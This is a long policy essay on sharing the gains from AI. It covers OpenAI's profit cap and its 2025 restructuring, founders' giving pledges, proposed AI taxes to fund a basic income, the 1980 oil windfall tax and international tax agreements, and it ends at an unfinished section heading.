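OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investment. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake. Anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit, so the cap amounted to a windfall clause with a top rate of 100%.

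OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. It expected lower multiples in later rounds. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors.

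These were serious safeguards against capture. But the nonprofit that would receive the excess also controlled the company, so its board could agree to give up its right to the excess. The announcement also left room for this, with the line "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

### How the cap loosened

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately, though later accounts often apply the 100-fold figure to all of them. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became the largest investor, was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what is known about changes to the caps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple, apparently for new investors. In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20%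 a year from 2025, a change OpenAI did not announce.

A cap that rises 20% a year doubles in under four years, and after ten rises it goes from 100 to 619. If the company grew by less than 20% a year, the cap would rise faster than the profits it was meant to limit, and the nonprofit might never receive anything. Only very sudden growth would still have pushed profits above the cap.

In late 2024, OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion on terms that made its profit cap expensive to keep. The money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business with ordinary, uncapped shares, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, later testified that restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank and Thrive Capital, as JBizNews reported in *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*.

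### What the attorneys general won

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and give the nonprofit shares to fund charity. Press reports valued those shares at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to block the plan. Attorneys general are the states' chief law officers and supervise charities on the public's behalf. After nearly a year of talks, both agreed not to object, in return for 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the plan and includes a former OpenAI employee, described the result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On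 safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

The foundation's stake also grew to 26%, then worth about $130 billion, but the profit caps were gone. Neither the group's account of the conditions nor its later checklist includes a minimum payout or protection for the 26% stake if the company issues more shares.

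I suspect the enforcers' interests help explain this. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who enforce it. The first item on California's list requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, and another covers holding charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians. A state that wants a company to stay will not press it as hard as a beneficiary with nothing else at stake would. The two offices could also supervise control over safety immediately, whereas the right to profits above the cap might have been worth nothing for decades.

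Regulators have asked for more in the past. Ebrahim cites Health Net, a nonprofit California health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators required 80% of its equity to go to a charitable foundation. OpenAI is not quite comparable, because outside investors already held claims on its profits.

### Comparing the old claim with the new one

Let V be everything the company eventually pays its owners, in today's money, and let C be the most that investors and employees could take under their caps. The old arrangement gave the nonprofit V − C if V was larger than C, and nothing otherwise. A plain 26% stake gives it 0.26V. The old right is worth more when

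V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C / 0.74

So the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new stake once the company is worth about 1.35 times the capped claims. OpenAI has never published C, and plausible values vary widely. Microsoft has invested $13.8 billion. If its cap were 8 times that sum, its claim would be limited to about $110 billion, but at 100 times the limit would be $1.38 trillion. The table shows the nonprofit's share, in trillions of dollars, for a low and a high value of C. It leaves out the warrant, any later issue of shares, and a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before.

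| Value of the company | Old right, C = 0.3 | Old right, C = 1.5 | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 7.8 |

The threshold is about $405 billion in the low case and $2.03 trillion in the high one. Below it, the foundation is better off with shares, which are worth something even if OpenAI is only an ordinary success. Above it, the foundation gives up 74 cents of every additional dollar. At a value of $10 trillion, C hardly matters, and the foundation loses between about $6 trillion and $7 trillion.

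A promise meant for extreme outcomes should be judged mostly by what it pays in those outcomes. Suppose C is $1 trillion and OpenAI will be worth either $500 billion or $30 trillion. The old right pays nothing in the first case and $29 trillion in the second, while the shares pay $130 billion or $7.8 trillion. The old right is worth more on average if the chance of the $30 trillion outcome is above about 0.6%. The exchange should therefore appeal to people who put that chance at one in a thousand, but not to people who believe what OpenAI said in 2019 about its prospects.

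### What the warrant might add

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price set now. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases as the price goes further above that mark. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers.

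In its 2025 tax filing, the foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as shares and warrants. If $26.8 billion is the warrant's own value, the standard option-pricing formula implies that it covers shares equal to between a tenth and a quarter of the company, assuming 4% interest and yearly price swings of 40% to 60%. If the figure is instead the current price of the shares it covers, they come to about 5% of the company.

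OpenAI would reach the tenfold mark at a value of about $5 trillion, if it issues no new shares. At $30 trillion, the warrant would add between $1.2 trillion and $6 trillion, giving the foundation $9 trillion to $14 trillion in all. The old right would have brought it $28 trillion or more. These are rough numbers, but even at $6 trillion the warrant would replace less than a third of what the foundation gave up in that outcome.

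If AI made OpenAI enormously profitable in 2030, the foundation would still wait until 2040 for its extra shares, and the promise could be renegotiated at any time before then. The warrant also depends on the share price, which large dividends hold down because the money leaves the company. OpenAI's owners could therefore grow rich while the price stayed below the required level. Contracts often adjust for this, but OpenAI has not published this one. Not For Private Gain also warns that a fixed deadline gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

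### Was it a fair exchange?

Critics regard the recapitalization as a transfer of the nonprofit's most valuable asset to investors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. According to Not For Private Gain, the exchange would be acceptable if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old claim, based on the projections OpenAI showed its investors, but this is unlikely, and anything less would be a loss for the public.

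*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argues for OpenAI that the foundation has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that its stake grows with the company. The point about timing is fair. The nonprofit's old right to profits above the cap had produced no money by 2025, and the nonprofit had shrunk in the meantime. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it began 2025 with about $14 million.

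The other part is that OpenAI needed uncapped shares to raise capital. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the deal, and OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion by June 2026. A smaller share of a larger company can be worth more, and the formula gives how much larger it must be. If C is $1 trillion and OpenAI would have been worth $1.5 trillion with the caps, it needs to reach $1.9 trillion without them for the 26% to match the old right, which seems quite possible. If it would have been worth $10 trillion with the caps, it needs to reach almost $35 trillion.

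The need for new capital also justifies uncapped shares in future rounds better than it justifies lifting the caps on money already invested. Existing investors gave up some contractual rights in the deal, and OpenAI had to give Microsoft something in return for its consent. Still, the deal removed the caps on existing investors' returns, though they had been willing to invest with the caps in place.

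In May 2025, Altman gave another reason for removing the caps, saying they made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI but not when there were many strong competitors. If that were the full explanation, the caps would have cost investors very little, and investors would have had little reason to insist on removing them.

### What the foundation has paid out

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. It has also committed $25 billion to health research and making society more resilient to AI, without saying when it will spend the money.

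The $1 billion is far more than the nonprofit ever gave under the cap, but it is only about 0.5% of the foundation's stake, which Not For Private Gain (2026) valued at close to $200 billion in September. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% a year, which would be $10 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to meet.

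The foundation has some excuse, because its wealth is almost entirely in shares that are not yet publicly traded. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public share offering, and the public version of that filing would normally disclose the warrant's terms. After an offering, the foundation could sell shares much more easily, but it would have reasons to keep them. Large sales could depress the price just when the company wants to raise money, and all but one of the foundation's directors in September also sat on the company's board.

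Selling shares would also weaken the foundation's control. Other shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. While the foundation holds 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote together to reach two-thirds. If it sold down to 10%, about 74% of the other shares would be enough. Every large grant funded with shares would therefore make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

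New share issues are already reducing the nonprofit's stake. A $200 billion holding in a company worth $852 billion is between 23% and 24%, down from 26%. The old right had a similar problem, because each new capped investor was entitled to be paid before the nonprofit.

### Who could reopen the promise

The foundation's board could agree to change the arrangement again, as its predecessor did in 2025. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a takeover, a change in the company's mission or a cut in its power over directors. Not For Private Gain's summary of this requirement does not list changes to the warrant, although both offices keep their general powers over charities. The conditions also require that, within a year of the deal, a second director besides the head of the safety committee sit only on the foundation's board. OpenAI had not named that director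 by September 2026.

New investors can press for changes whenever the company needs money, as they did in 2024. The government may become another party, because OpenAI has proposed giving it shares. OpenAI has not said whether these would come out of the foundation's holding.

Fewer people could object, since the public generally cannot sue over a charity's decisions. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, did sue. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and to make Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that when Musk was asked whether capped returns for investors had been acceptable, he said it depended on how high the cap was. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would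 appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

That leaves the two attorneys general, who would be fighting one of the world's most valuable companies on behalf of people who mostly cannot vote for them.

### Promises by founders

A founder can also promise to give away a personal fortune, without binding the company. The best-known example is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The commitment is moral, and no court can enforce it. Altman signed the pledge in 2024.

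In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, published in 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank in Washington, judged that 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise. Among the original American signatories still alive, it found one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had already given enough. The others have not broken the promise, since they may still give in their wills. But 32 of the 57 who signed in 2010 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a signatory could have given away 5% of their fortune every year and still become richer.

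Signatories have little incentive either to keep the promise or to break it. Signing costs nothing, and they can delay payment until death, after which a bad reputation cannot hurt them much. But billionaires give up little comfort by parting with half of their fortunes. Founders do lose control, since their fortunes usually consist of shares in their own companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has no profit cap. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match those pledges.

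An 80% pledge is larger than the Giving Pledge asks for, but it covers only what the founders own. If they held 15% of the company between them, they would be promising 12% of its value, less than half of the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, and the other shareholders would not have to give anything. The pledge has an advantage over a profit cap because it costs the company's other owners nothing, so no investor has a reason to demand its removal.

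Whether the founders pay depends on when they give up their shares. They cannot take back shares they have moved into a charity or a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor can recommend grants. Until then, founders who have only announced an intention to give can reconsider every year, and the sum at stake grows as the company does. Anthropic began moving towards a public offering in June 2026. Once its shares trade freely, its founders will no longer be able to say that they have nothing they can easily give.

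## Taxing AI to pay for a basic income

Governments can tax AI companies and their founders rather than rely on their generosity. Two leading AI companies accept this in principle. Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has called for a basic income funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper that floats taxes on automated labour and a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and company profits.

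### The size of the bill

A basic income of $1,000 a month for about 340 million US residents would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. Paying only adults would cut the cost to $3.2 trillion. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in its 2025 financial year, including about $450 billion from taxes on company profits.

The profits of the largest technology companies are small beside these sums. NVIDIA's profit is $270 billion a year, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together earned roughly $470 billion before tax in their 2025 financial years, which makes a total of about $740 billion. If the government took all of it, including the large part that has nothing to do with AI, it could pay each resident about $180 a month. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would add nothing, because they make no profit and so pay no federal tax on profits (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*).

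The table shows the tax on each base that would raise $4.1 trillion if nobody changed their behaviour. The electricity figure is derived from a projection for a 2026 bill by Representative Andrea Salinas, reported in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

| Tax base | Rough size now | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of the five companies | $740 billion | 550% |
| Electricity used by US data centres | 176 billion kilowatt-hours | $23 per kilowatt-hour |
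| US wages and salaries | $13 trillion | 31% |
| US consumer spending | $21 trillion | 19% |

Wages are one of the two bases large enough today, but they are also the base that AI threatens. Ramzanali puts the share of federal revenue that comes from taxing labour at about three-quarters. If wages fell by half, the government would lose nearly $2 trillion a year, and taxes on AI would have to fill that gap before they paid for anything new. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the economy:

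(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Here a is the share of income that goes to capital, and e measures how much people cut back on work when taxes rise. With e = 0.5, the ceiling is 49% of the economy when capital earns 35% of income, and below 10% when capital earns 90%.

### Company profits

Companies are legally responsible for paying the tax on their profits, but their shareholders bear most of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office assigns about a quarter of it to workers, whose wages grow more slowly if companies invest less.

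Large companies pay well below the official American corporate tax rate of 21%. Ramzanali cites estimated rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. Those four and NVIDIA received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ending these breaks would raise about $18 a month for each US resident.

One of the largest tax breaks lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers and saves $21 in tax, so it has put in $79 of its own money. If the servers bring in $110 a year later, it pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, a 10% return, which is what it would have earned with no tax. If they bring in $200, the company keeps $158 and doubles its money, again as it would have without tax, while the government collects $42 after giving up $21. The tax therefore collects almost nothing from ordinary investments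 and a good deal from very successful ones, without discouraging either. But American law also lets companies deduct interest on the money they borrow, which can turn the tax on an ordinary investment into a subsidy.

An AI company can also shift profits by selling its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to a subsidiary in a low-tax country while their value is still uncertain. The global minimum tax, set at 15% for large companies in participating countries, reduces the tax saved this way. Founders and investors can avoid tax more simply by keeping their shares. The United States taxes a gain only when the owner sells, and cancels the tax on it if the owner dies first, so a higher rate gives the richest shareholders another reason to borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

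### Economic rents

Economists would rather tax rents, which are returns above what was needed to attract the investment. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment, since it would have happened anyway. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect rents to become a more valuable target for taxation if a few companies dominate AI, but they warn that a high profit may instead be the reward for taking a risk.

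Suppose ten companies each invest $100 billion in advanced AI. One of them earns $1,100 billion and the others lose their whole investment. The average return is only 10%, though the winner seems to have made an enormous rent. If the government then takes half of the winner's $1,000 billion gain, the ten companies together get back $600 billion of the $1,000 billion they invested. None of them would have invested if they had expected this tax.

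The government could solve most of this by refunding half of each loser's loss. It would collect $500 billion from the winner and pay $450 billion to the nine losers, which would leave investors an average return of 5%. But once the winner was known, the government would have an incentive to break its promise, since sending $450 billion to nine failed AI companies would gain it no votes.

Companies can also disguise rents as costs, for example by paying founders enormous salaries or paying royalties to an affiliate. When a government cannot tell rents from ordinary returns, Korinek and Lockwood find that it should tax the mixture more heavily than it would tax ordinary returns alone, because the part of the tax that falls on rents does no harm.

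### AI usage

AI companies usually bill business customers by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. A government could tax the number of tokens or the payments for them. A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and increase as unemployment rises above that level, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported such taxes.

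The money would pay for a jobs programme, a more modest aim than a basic income. A 3% tax would fund a basic income of $1,000 a month only if AI sales reached $136 trillion, more than the world economy produces. DuckDuckGo's founder said his company would pay a 10% tax on tokens, but even at that rate sales would have to reach $41 trillion, more than the American economy produces.

AI companies would pay a token tax, but their customers would bear most of the cost wherever competition keeps prices close to costs. Casar rightly notes in an op-ed in The American Prospect that companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. Irwin and colleagues point out that only the provider sees how many tokens a model generates, so it can bill customers for too many. Under the tax, it would also gain by reporting too few to the government. The researchers propose that cloud companies, which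 run the models, check the count. This works less well for a company such as Google that runs its models in its own data centres, because it would be checking its own count.

A fixed tax per token would quickly become too large relative to the price as tokens get cheaper. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is 10 cents, or 1%. If prices fall tenfold a year, the tax reaches 100% of the price after two years. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the recent fall at about 200-fold a year, which would push the tax to 200% after one year. The tax on a sentence would also depend on its language and on how a company's software splits words into tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids these problems, but companies could understate the price. For example, a company could add AI to a $30 office subscription and claim that the AI accounts for only $1 of it.

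Taxing business use also raises costs throughout the economy. If a bank buys software from a firm that built it with AI, and that firm's supplier also used AI, the government taxes parts of the same product several times. The firms could avoid this by merging or by developing AI themselves, a risk that Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, raise for taxes on purchased AI. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only what households buy. Casar's bill deliberately targets business use, because replacing a worker with AI currently saves an employer payroll tax. According to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

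### One company's choice

Suppose an American company answers customer-service questions for airlines and banks. It buys $100 million of AI usage a year from an American provider, which passes any tax on to its customers in full. Using a foreign provider instead would cost $104 million a year, including new contracts and security checks. Using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would cost $108 million a year, including rented chips, extra engineers and the cost of somewhat worse answers. The table gives the company's yearly costs, in millions of dollars, if the tax applies only to American providers.

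| Tax rate | Stay and pay the tax | Provider abroad | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 103 | 104 | 108 |
| 6% | 106 | 104 | 108 |
| 10% | 110 | 104 | 108 |

The tax raises $3 million at 3% and nothing at either higher rate. A rate that rises with unemployment would therefore push this customer abroad just when the jobs programme needed more money. But the American provider might cut its price to keep the customer. The cut would have to be about $2 million at 6%, and the provider's shareholders would bear part of the tax.

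Basing the tax on the customer's location would close the first route. The foreign provider would then cost $110 million at the 6% rate and $114 million at the 10% rate. The government could collect the tax from the American company, whose accounts it can inspect, even if the provider had no office in the country. Households that buy from a foreign website would be harder to tax.

At a 10% tax rate, the open-weight model is still the cheapest choice, and using it involves no sale that the government could tax. Casar's bill would tax the company that runs the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Suppose that tax is $10 million, with no further penalty. Running the model and denying the motive would then cost the company $108 million plus $10 million times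 the chance that the government proves its case. That is cheaper than staying and paying $110 million as long as the chance is below one in five. A company that stopped hiring instead of dismissing people could probably keep the chance below that.

### Computing power and electricity

A tax on electricity is much harder to evade. Salinas's bill would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 for each resident. Data centre operators would pay the tax and pass the cost on to the companies that rent their computers, and eventually to those companies' customers.

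Jason Valenti, a product manager from Pennsylvania, proposed a smaller fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour, or about half a cent for an hour's use of an AI chip. It would apply only to sites with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips. He argues for charging at the electricity meter because it stays in place when a data centre's tenants change, and because the fee would then apply equally to open-weight and commercial models. He pairs the fee with a windfall clause that starts when a company's profits reach about $275 billion a year, which he describes as roughly triple those of the most profitable companies in history. NVIDIA's profits over the last four quarters are within a few billion dollars of that threshold.

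A company can't hide a data centre from its electricity supplier, but it can build the next one in another country. Its decision would depend on the tax rate. Suppose an AI chip rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Salinas's tax would add 1.4 cents to the hourly price, less than half a percent, and hardly any companies would move to avoid it. A tax ten times as high would add nearly 5%, which would affect where companies build, and would raise at most $52 a year for each resident.

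The experts Leddy quotes disagree about how mobile data centres are. Analysts at the Tax Foundation think ending American tax breaks for data centres could push investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute fears that blocking data centres would push investment overseas, but predicts that companies will build them without any subsidy because demand is so strong. Virginia has already approved a tax on the electricity data centres use, so its lawmakers evidently expect most of them to stay.

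Taxing computing power discourages companies from building it, and Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* argues that it does about as badly as a tax can on economists' usual tests. Korinek and Lockwood agree that it is a poor choice for now, but they recommend it for a more distant economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest nearly everything it earns, so that taxes on wages and household spending would miss most of the wealth. They note that the government would then have to weigh revenue now against growth, because AI capital grows faster when it is taxed less. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. At that rate, raising $4.1 trillion a year would require about $102 trillion of AI capital, close to what the world economy now produces in a year.

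### Dependence on public data

In June 2026, the researcher Nicholas Vincent suggested instead taxing AI companies for the public data they train on, which includes Wikipedia, public code, web pages and the traces that users leave behind. The government would presume that a set share of a company's rents came from this data, with a larger share for more capable systems. A company could lower its tax by proving that it had licensed its data or otherwise obtained it fairly.

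In Vincent's example, a company earns $10 billion a year in rents and the presumed share is 50%, so it owes tax on $5 billion. If it proves that half of the data behind its model's abilities came from licensed sources, it owes tax on $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 40%, which is not part of his proposal, this would save the company $1 billion a year. The company should be willing to spend up to that much on licences, so money would reach writers and programmers even if the government collected little.

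The company would save just as much by setting up a subsidiary to collect data cheaply and then buying a licence from it at a high price. Vincent would have tax officials examine such deals, and he would trace artificial training data back to the sources of the model that produced it. He would also tax revenue where customers use the AI, so that the company could not avoid the tax by moving the training abroad.

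The proposal still requires measuring rents, with all the difficulties of a rent tax, and also requires measuring capability. Companies now want their models to score well on tests, but under this tax a low score would save them money. Vincent accepts that the scheme fails if companies capture the auditors. The tax would also discourage training on free public data, even though one company's use of a web page doesn't leave less for others. It would also favour companies rich enough to buy licences.

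### Consumption

Shops and other sellers pay a consumption tax to the government, and their customers bear most of it through higher prices. Companies would find it hard to escape the tax by moving production, because a government can tax imports and exempt exports. An American household would pay the same rate whether its AI came from California or from abroad. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect such taxes from sellers of digital services.

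At today's level of consumer spending, a tax of about 19% on all of it would pay for the basic income. If lawmakers exempted half of that spending, such as rent and medical care, the rate would have to double. Most people would get back more than they paid. Someone who spends $30,000 a year would pay about $5,800 and receive $12,000, and only those who spend more than about $62,000 a year would pay more than they received.

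Korinek and Lockwood regard consumption as the main thing to tax while AI is replacing workers but people still do most of the spending. A steady consumption tax does not discourage saving or investment, because it takes the same share of money spent now or later. They show that it is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys goods worth $80, as if the government had taken 20% of the money. The tax appeals partly because owners cannot avoid it by undoing their past saving. But a government that had surprised owners with the tax once could raise it again, and owners who expected that would spend sooner or leave.

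Under a tax on spending, the owners of AI companies would pay little while they reinvested their gains. A founder with $100 billion who spends $50 million a year would pay less than $10 million a year. Growiec and colleagues would tax capital to fund a basic income because they expect computers and robots to become the scarcest part of an automated economy and to earn nearly all its income. Korinek and Lockwood would rely on taxing capital only in the more distant economy they describe. The two papers disagree mainly about how long owners will spend enough for a tax on spending to raise much money from them.

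### The oil windfall profit tax of 1980

The United States has taxed a windfall before. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter began to lift price controls on American oil while world prices were soaring, and Congress passed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act in April 1980 to recover part of the producers' gain. Despite its name, the act taxed each barrel of oil, not profits. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between the selling price and an inflation-adjusted base price set by law.

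The rate depended on the type of oil. If a barrel from an old field had a base price of about $13 and sold for $35, the windfall was $22, and at the top rate of 70% the producer owed $15.40. A barrel of newly discovered oil sold at the same price had a base price of about $17 and a rate of 30%, so the producer owed $5.40. Refiners could use either barrel the same way, but producers saved $10 if theirs counted as new. Small independent producers also won lower rates on their first thousand barrels a day. Companies could deduct the tax from profits taxed at 46%, so each dollar it collected raised government revenue by only about 54 cents.

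Officials expected the US windfall profit tax on crude oil to raise $393 billion by 1990, or $175 billion after the resulting loss of income tax, according to Salvatore Lazzari's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (Congressional Research Service, 2006). It raised about $80 billion, or $38 billion after that loss, roughly $20 a year for each American. The forecasts assumed that oil would stay expensive, but in 1986 its price fell to around $15, below even the lowest base price, and the tax stopped raising money. A basic income that depended on this tax would have shrunk to about a fifth of its planned size and then disappeared.

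Lazzari estimated that the tax cut American oil production by between 1.2% and 8% and raised dependence on imports by between 3% and 13%. Importers did not pay it, so it favoured foreign oil, just as a tax on American AI providers would favour foreign ones. Nirupama Rao's 2018 study of wells in California found that a 10% fall in the after-tax price reduced output by about 3%. A badly designed AI tax would probably lose more of its base, because users can send their questions to AI models abroad, whereas oil wells cannot move.

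Congress repealed the tax in August 1988. By then it raised almost nothing, and oil companies still had to do the paperwork. No group of voters received a payment from it, so nobody had much reason to defend it. When oil passed $140 a barrel in 2008, the United States had no windfall tax. Valenti expects everyone to defend his electricity fee because everyone would own an equal share of the fund it pays into. But he also forecasts that in its first decade the fee would collect only a few billion dollars and nobody would receive a payment, which would leave it as vulnerable to repeal as the oil tax was in 1988.

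### Whether recipients would work less

A basic income costs more than the payments themselves if people respond by working less and paying less tax. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest American test at this level of payment. From late 2020 to late 2023, it gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, with the amounts assigned by lottery. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois, in households with incomes below three times the official poverty line.

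Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Those who received $1,000 a month earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. They were 2 percentage points less likely to be employed and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by at least 21 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

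If all 267 million American adults reduced their earnings by $1,500 a year, they would earn $400 billion less in total. If household income instead fell by 21 cents for every dollar paid out, the loss would be about $860 billion. If the government lost 25 cents in tax on each dollar no longer earned, it would lose between $100 billion and $215 billion a year, adding 2.5% to 5% to the cost of the basic income. These estimates extrapolate from the trial and may be too high, because retired people have few earnings to give up and people with low incomes may react more strongly than others to $1,000 a month. They may also be too low, because the trial's payments ended after three years, so few people could safely leave a career, and because the trial did not have to tax anyone to raise the money.

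Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, although its politicians argue over the amount. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had closely resembled it before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans in work but raised the share in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Their explanation is that some people worked less, but residents' local spending created jobs in shops and services.

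Their result suggests that a small payment costs the government little beyond the payment. But Alaska usually pays between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, about a tenth of the basic income considered here, so its experience offers little evidence about larger sums. Alaska's money also comes from oil that it sells mostly to outsiders, whereas a national payment funded by American customers' spending on AI would reduce spending at local shops as well as add to it.

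Paying every US resident $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion, a little under half of what the five technology companies now earn before tax. An AI tax could plausibly cover that if the companies' profits grew severalfold and the government could still tax them.

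## Agreements between countries: the global minimum tax and the deep seabed

A government can tax an AI company only where its laws reach. The largest AI companies are American and sell to the whole world, so people elsewhere can count on a share of the profits only if governments agree to one, and no court can force a government to keep such an agreement. Two existing agreements show how much the design matters. The global minimum tax, which governments negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, makes large companies pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. The deep-seabed regime, part of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, promises all of humanity a share in the proceeds of mining the ocean floor. Individual countries could gain by acting outside either agreement. The minimum tax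 now brings in billions of euros a year, while the seabed regime has not yet distributed any mining income.

### Tax competition

Countries compete for companies by cutting their tax rates. Suppose two countries each tax $10 billion of profits at 25% and collect $2.5 billion. If one cuts its rate to 15% and companies shift all their profits there, it collects $3 billion and the other collects nothing. The other country then does better if it matches the cut to win back its $10 billion of profits. Each now collects $1.5 billion, $1 billion less than at the start, and either could gain by cutting again.

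Small countries have the most to gain from cutting their tax rates. A country with $1 billion of profits at home gives up $200 million by cutting its rate from 25% to 5%, and it comes out ahead once it attracts more than $4 billion of profits from elsewhere. A country with $1 trillion of profits would have to attract more than $4 trillion. The world's average official tax rate on company profits fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 24% in recent years. A simple promise not to undercut one another would have done little to stop this, because every country that signed would have had a reason to break it.

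### How the minimum tax works

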